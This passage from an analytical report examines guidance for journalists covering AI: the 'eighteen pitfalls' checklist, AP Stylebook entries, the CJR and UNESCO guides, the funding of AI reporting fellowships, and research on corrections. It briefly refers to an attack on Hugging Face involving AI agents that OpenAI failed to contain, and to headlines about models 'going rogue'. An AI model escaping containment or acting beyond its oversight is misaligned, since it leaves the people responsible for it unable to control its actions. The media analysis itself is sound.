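| Missing limitations | 13. leaving them out; 14. playing them down; 15. labelling those who raise them "skeptics"; 16. ignoring human labour; 17. performance figures without caveats; 18. calling AI an inscrutable black box |

The checklist has an example of each pitfall but no counts, so it doesn't show which ones are common.

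*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the post that introduced the checklist, reports 19 problems in a single New York Times feature from December 2019. The feature, about the homework-marking program Bakpax, supplied the examples for seven of the pitfalls.

Two of the seven are plain errors. The feature claimed that the program "teaches itself how to score" (pitfall 8), but the program compared students' answers with correct ones that somebody had entered. The feature also cited a study as showing that machine-learning systems could help students more than human tutors do (pitfall 9). The study never mentions machine learning, which an editor could have found by searching the text.

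Three more involve misleading presentation. The feature gave no evidence for crediting a "machine-learning revolution" with the first real progress in automated teaching (5). It raised one possible drawback, privacy, and let the developer dismiss it (13). It said online courses had "freed teachers from lecturing", without mentioning the people who record the lectures (16).

The remaining two complaints are weaker. Kapoor and Narayanan object to the claim that Bakpax can "read students' handwriting", because the company used the same words on its website (12). But a company's use of a phrase doesn't make it false, and most readers would take "read" to mean that the program can recognise the letters. They also object to the claim that AI was starting to "take over" tasks such as grading (1), but people also use that phrase about ordinary machines, such as washing machines.

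### Using the checklist for AGI and for agents

Most of the pitfalls concern overselling a product, but several apply directly to stories about AGI. A headline that names a single year for AGI's arrival is an unjustified prediction (7). The claim that "half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction" misreports a survey (9). Reporting GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score without mentioning the harness presents a performance figure without caveats (17).

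Pitfall 11 also applies, but it covers only company staff being too optimistic about their products, and in September 2026 some of the most alarming claims came from current or former staff. None of the 18 pitfalls deals specifically with exaggerated danger, though the post ends with a remark that stories about AI wiping out humanity "overshadow current real-world problems". Hoes and Gilardi later found little evidence among readers for this distraction hypothesis.

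The AI agents of 2026 have made parts of the first group outdated. Pitfall 1 covers any description of AI as acting independently of human supervision, and even the suggestion that it "may soon be able to do so". This was good advice about a homework program, but a reporter who followed it could not describe what happened in the attack on Hugging Face. A better version would have reporters find out who set the task, which steps the system chose and which safeguards the developer had removed.

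The explanation of pitfall 4, that AI tools work only in "a narrow range of settings", no longer fits general-purpose models either. It is still worth stating the conditions under which a model beat people.

Pitfall 18 was debatable from the start. In it, Kapoor and Narayanan say that describing AI as a black box is a category error, because this lets developers avoid responsibility for their design choices. But OpenAI can be responsible for failing to contain its agents even though METR's investigators could only infer why the agents behaved as they did.

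### The Associated Press rules

Style rules are harder for reporters to ignore than checklists because editors can apply them to every story. Many newsrooms outside the Associated Press use its stylebook. In August 2023, the agency added ten terms and guidance on covering AI, according to Meir in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. Under the guidance, journalists should not attribute human characteristics to AI systems or use gendered pronouns for them. A committee was meeting monthly to discuss the subject, and one person involved told Fortune (2023) that the guidance would need updating.

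A university's copy of the Associated Press' *AI* entries, which predates the latest edition, includes one on artificial general intelligence. The entry defines AGI as AI that performs as well as people, or better, across a wide variety of tasks. Its warning that "AI" and "AGI" are not synonyms addresses Kaiser's complaint about the word "AI". It advises reporters to write the term out instead of using "AGI", consider the motives of anyone who claims to have built it, and "beware of so-called breakthroughs". The entry mentions disagreement about how long AGI will take, but gives no advice on extinction, forecasts or surveys of experts, where many errors about AGI risk occur.

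The entry on algorithms also conflicts with pitfall 18, because it states that the creators of some highly complex systems do not always fully understand them. A reporter who uses both guides will have to choose which one to follow on this point.

The 58th edition of the Stylebook, published in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, brought a second conflict. According to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026), its new entry on AI agents describes them as systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution. The entry advises reporters to explain what the agent in their story is for. This definition attributes independence to AI agents, which pitfall 1 advises against. It doesn't contradict AP's ban on attributing human characteristics to AI, since a machine can act without feeling anything.

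Garance Burke, the investigative reporter who led work on the 2023 chapter, told the Reuters Institute that coverage was in a "hype cycle, or what some might call a doom cycle". She recommended that reporters ask how a system works, where people use it, how well it performs, who makes money from it and whom it may harm. These questions work well for a welfare algorithm, but most of them can't be answered for a forecast about a system that doesn't exist yet. When asked about alarmist coverage, Burke recommended accuracy and nuance, which was less specific than her warning about developers who call their tools revolutionary.

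A style rule also works only when people apply it. Almost three years after the Associated Press published its guidance, The Philadelphia Inquirer ran one of the agency's reports under a headline about OpenAI's models "going rogue". Whether the newspaper or the agency wrote the headline, the guidance did not prevent the use of that phrase.

### The Columbia Journalism Review guide and the UNESCO handbook

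Kapoor and the reporters Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen wrote a short guide, the Pulitzer Center's *How To Report Better on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the Columbia Journalism Review also published in July 2023. It explains how developers train and test a model and what a reporter should ask at each stage. If a company claims 95% accuracy, for example, the reporter should ask whether it tested the model on realistic cases or only on a held-back part of the original data.

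One of the guide's examples is a program from the healthcare company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis. Kapoor gave the figures in a talk to science writers, which the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing summarised in *Researcher encourages journalists to understand varied risks posed by uses of AI*. The program had originally scored between 0.76 and 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, but it scored 0.63 when researchers tested it on nearly 30,000 hospital patients. Before that test, any reporter who asked Epic for an independent evaluation would have learned that none existed.

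The guide is less useful for covering AGI. In it, Emily Bender complains that companies now present their models as "everything machines" and that "you can't test that claim". The guide concludes that journalists should not believe such claims without real-world validation. That is sensible for a product on sale, but it gives reporters no way to judge a warning about future systems, because nobody can validate such a warning in advance.

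UNESCO's *Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is a handbook for journalism teachers. Its seven modules include one on cultural myths about AI and one on patterns of storytelling, and it provides reading lists and assignments. It can reach reporters before they form habits, but only as fast as colleges adopt it. In a foreword, the former UNESCO official Guy Berger advises journalists not to imply that "AI" has one clear meaning. However, the preface calls the language model GPT-3 "the robot" when it gives the instruction the editors typed to generate a passage.

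The handbook reprints the 18 pitfalls, and Kapoor and Narayanan are among its contributing experts. The checklist, the magazine guide and the handbook all describe hype as the main problem, but Kapoor contributed to all three, so they are not fully independent sources for that view.

### Who pays for training and reporting

The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that funds journalism, offers courses for reporters and editors and a fellowship. In September 2026 it announced nine fellows from five continents, each of whom receives up to $25,000 and ten months of support to investigate subjects such as surveillance and the models that governments use to make decisions. The center has its own opinion about AGI coverage, and in the announcement, *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, it accused technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking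 and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives".

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism began in 2022. Its fellows take a three-month course and then spend nine months as reporters in a newsroom. The center's *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement" and reports that it plans to give newsrooms and other reporting projects $10 million by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the first grant, of $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, who says that the people building AI are the most scared of it.

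Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists almost $26 million in donations to Tarbell since 2022. The last column is calculated from the entry's figures.

| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
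| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| All others | $39,193 | 0.2% |

The database relies on public sources and may miss some gifts, but one foundation clearly supplies most of the money. Coefficient Giving manages the giving of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

### OpenAI's complaint

In the autumn of 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, also helped fund Tarbell. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, though not about the reporting itself. NBC then added a note disclosing the connection.

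NBC should have printed the note from the start, because readers would want to know that a group in the story had given money to the reporter's sponsor. But the connection was thin, because the Future of Life Institute supplied less than 1% of Tarbell's recorded money and, according to its own record of the grant, *Tarbell* (2025), earmarked it for a separate programme that funds established journalists. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani.

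Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, replied that it keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work and never directs coverage. He found it telling that OpenAI was attacking the reporting instead of "addressing the factual findings". Naina Bajekal of Coefficient Giving also denied any involvement in coverage decisions. People at three of the news organisations told Tani that fellows work under the newsroom's editors. Tani thought that fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but that editors should think carefully before taking reporters paid by a group with a point of view. Semafor, where he works, had also briefly had a fellow.

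The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. The fellows also wrote about deepfakes, chatbots and self-harm, cheating, and the energy that data centres use. Many reporters without a sponsor cover these subjects too, and the Examiner did not compare the fellows with colleagues on the same desks, so its review can't show that the money changed what anyone wrote.

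Crosson's firewall answers the charge that donors dictate stories, but donors can still influence coverage in other ways. The Examiner points out that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. A grant that keeps an AI reporter employed while other jobs are cut shifts a newsroom's attention towards AI, however independent the reporter is. A grant can also have a narrower purpose than "journalism". The Future of Life Institute's record specifies reporting on "current & future harms from AI", not on its benefits. None of this makes an article inaccurate, but it can affect which articles get written.

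*Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, published by a partisan newsletter in November 2026, renewed the objection. The writer complains that four Tarbell fellows published articles about the head of Nvidia on the same day and calls this "one message". But by the writer's own account, the four articles dealt with different questions, and the demand for Huang's resignation came from the editor of Transformer, Tarbell's publication. Reporters at rival outlets often cover a big story on the same day.

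The newsletter's better argument is that a fellow who writes about OpenAI may be writing about a competitor of a company in which Tarbell's main donors invested. Tallinn led an early round of investment in Anthropic, and Moskovitz took part. Readers wouldn't learn this from a note that names only Tarbell. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* does name Coefficient Giving as its main funder, and claims editorial independence from it.

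AI companies also fund journalism. *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (Axios, July 2026) describes a project in which newsrooms build AI tools for tasks such as fundraising and translation. In September OpenAI (2026) announced a programme with the journalism schools at Northwestern and the City University of New York. This money is mainly for using AI rather than reporting on it, but a newsroom that depends on it has a reason to be less critical of the donor. Berger's foreword to the UNESCO handbook says that any sponsorship of journalists or their work should be disclosed, a rule that would apply to all these cases.

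### Answering a false story

People who know the facts can reply after an error is published, with mixed results. Vice changed its headline about the killer drone after the US Air Force denied the story, but British newspapers kept calling ENIAC an electronic brain after Hartree's letter. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face complains in the Columbia Journalism Review guide that inaccurate headlines influence lawmakers and that she and others then have to try to fix the damage.

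Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, compared preventing false beliefs with correcting them in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018). Drawing on psychology and research into misinformation about climate change, he concluded that false beliefs are hard to correct, so prevention is especially valuable. To prevent them, he suggested measures such as educating prominent people before they speak about superintelligence and making sure that spreading falsehoods damages a person's reputation. To correct them, he suggested building agreement among experts and making it visible, warning people in advance about misleading claims, and explaining why a claim is false. Baum did not test these strategies. Publicizing expert agreement can also help only where it exists. Experts agree that AI does not need a robot body to cause harm, but they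 disagree about how large the risk is.

A well-known psychology experiment shows why a denial often isn't enough. Participants read messages about a warehouse fire, one of which blames paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard. A later message says that the cupboard was empty. Many participants remember the correction but still mention the paint when asked what caused the smoke. Fewer do so if they also read about another cause, such as arson.

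The same principle could improve replies to stories about AI. Readers who are told only that Facebook's engineers did not panic are left wondering why the engineers stopped the programs from inventing a language. A reply gives readers another explanation to remember if it adds that the engineers changed the training because they wanted programs that could negotiate with people in English.

### Whether any of this works

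No published study appears to have compared AI coverage before and after a newsroom adopted a checklist, a style rule or a course. The Associated Press rule would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could count the phrases that attribute feelings to AI in the agency's stories from the year before August 2023 and the year after, and do the same for an agency without such a rule. If the phrases became less common at both, the rule probably wasn't the reason.

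The most encouraging evidence comes from coverage of another subject, suicide. In 1987 experts in Vienna gave newspapers guidelines for reporting suicides on the city's underground railway. The papers largely stopped printing dramatic reports, and the number of suicides and attempts there fell by more than 80% within months. There was no comparison city, so something else may have contributed. The rule was also simpler than anything in the AI guides, because it only required a handful of newspapers to print less about one kind of event, which a news desk can easily check.

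For science news, the press release may be a better place to intervene than the newsroom. Sumner and colleagues (2014) examined 462 health-related press releases from British universities. When a release exaggerated a cause-and-effect claim, 81% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release didn't. This fits the history of the perceptron, whose promoters made large claims before reporters did.

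Adams and colleagues (2019) then ran a randomised trial of 312 health-related press releases, in which some press offices received suggestions for matching their claims to the evidence. In the groups that received suggestions, 56% of news headlines fitted the evidence, compared with 52% in the others. The effect was small partly because press officers often ignored the suggestions. Where the releases did fit the evidence, 60% of headlines also fitted, compared with 32% where they didn't, though this comparison was not between randomised groups. More careful releases received as much coverage as the others. An AI company or laboratory that includes the test conditions in its announcement may therefore get more accurate stories without losing publicity, if editors treat AI news as they treat health news.

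Correcting readers afterwards is less reliable. Chan and Albarracín (2023) combined 205 results, from about 61,000 participants, on correcting false claims about science. The average correction moved beliefs by 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect that chance could explain. Corrections worked better when they were detailed, and when the subject wasn't politically polarised. Most newspaper corrections are only a sentence or two long, and by the autumn of 2026 American politicians were arguing openly about AI, so a correction to a story about AGI risk is likely to change beliefs less than average.
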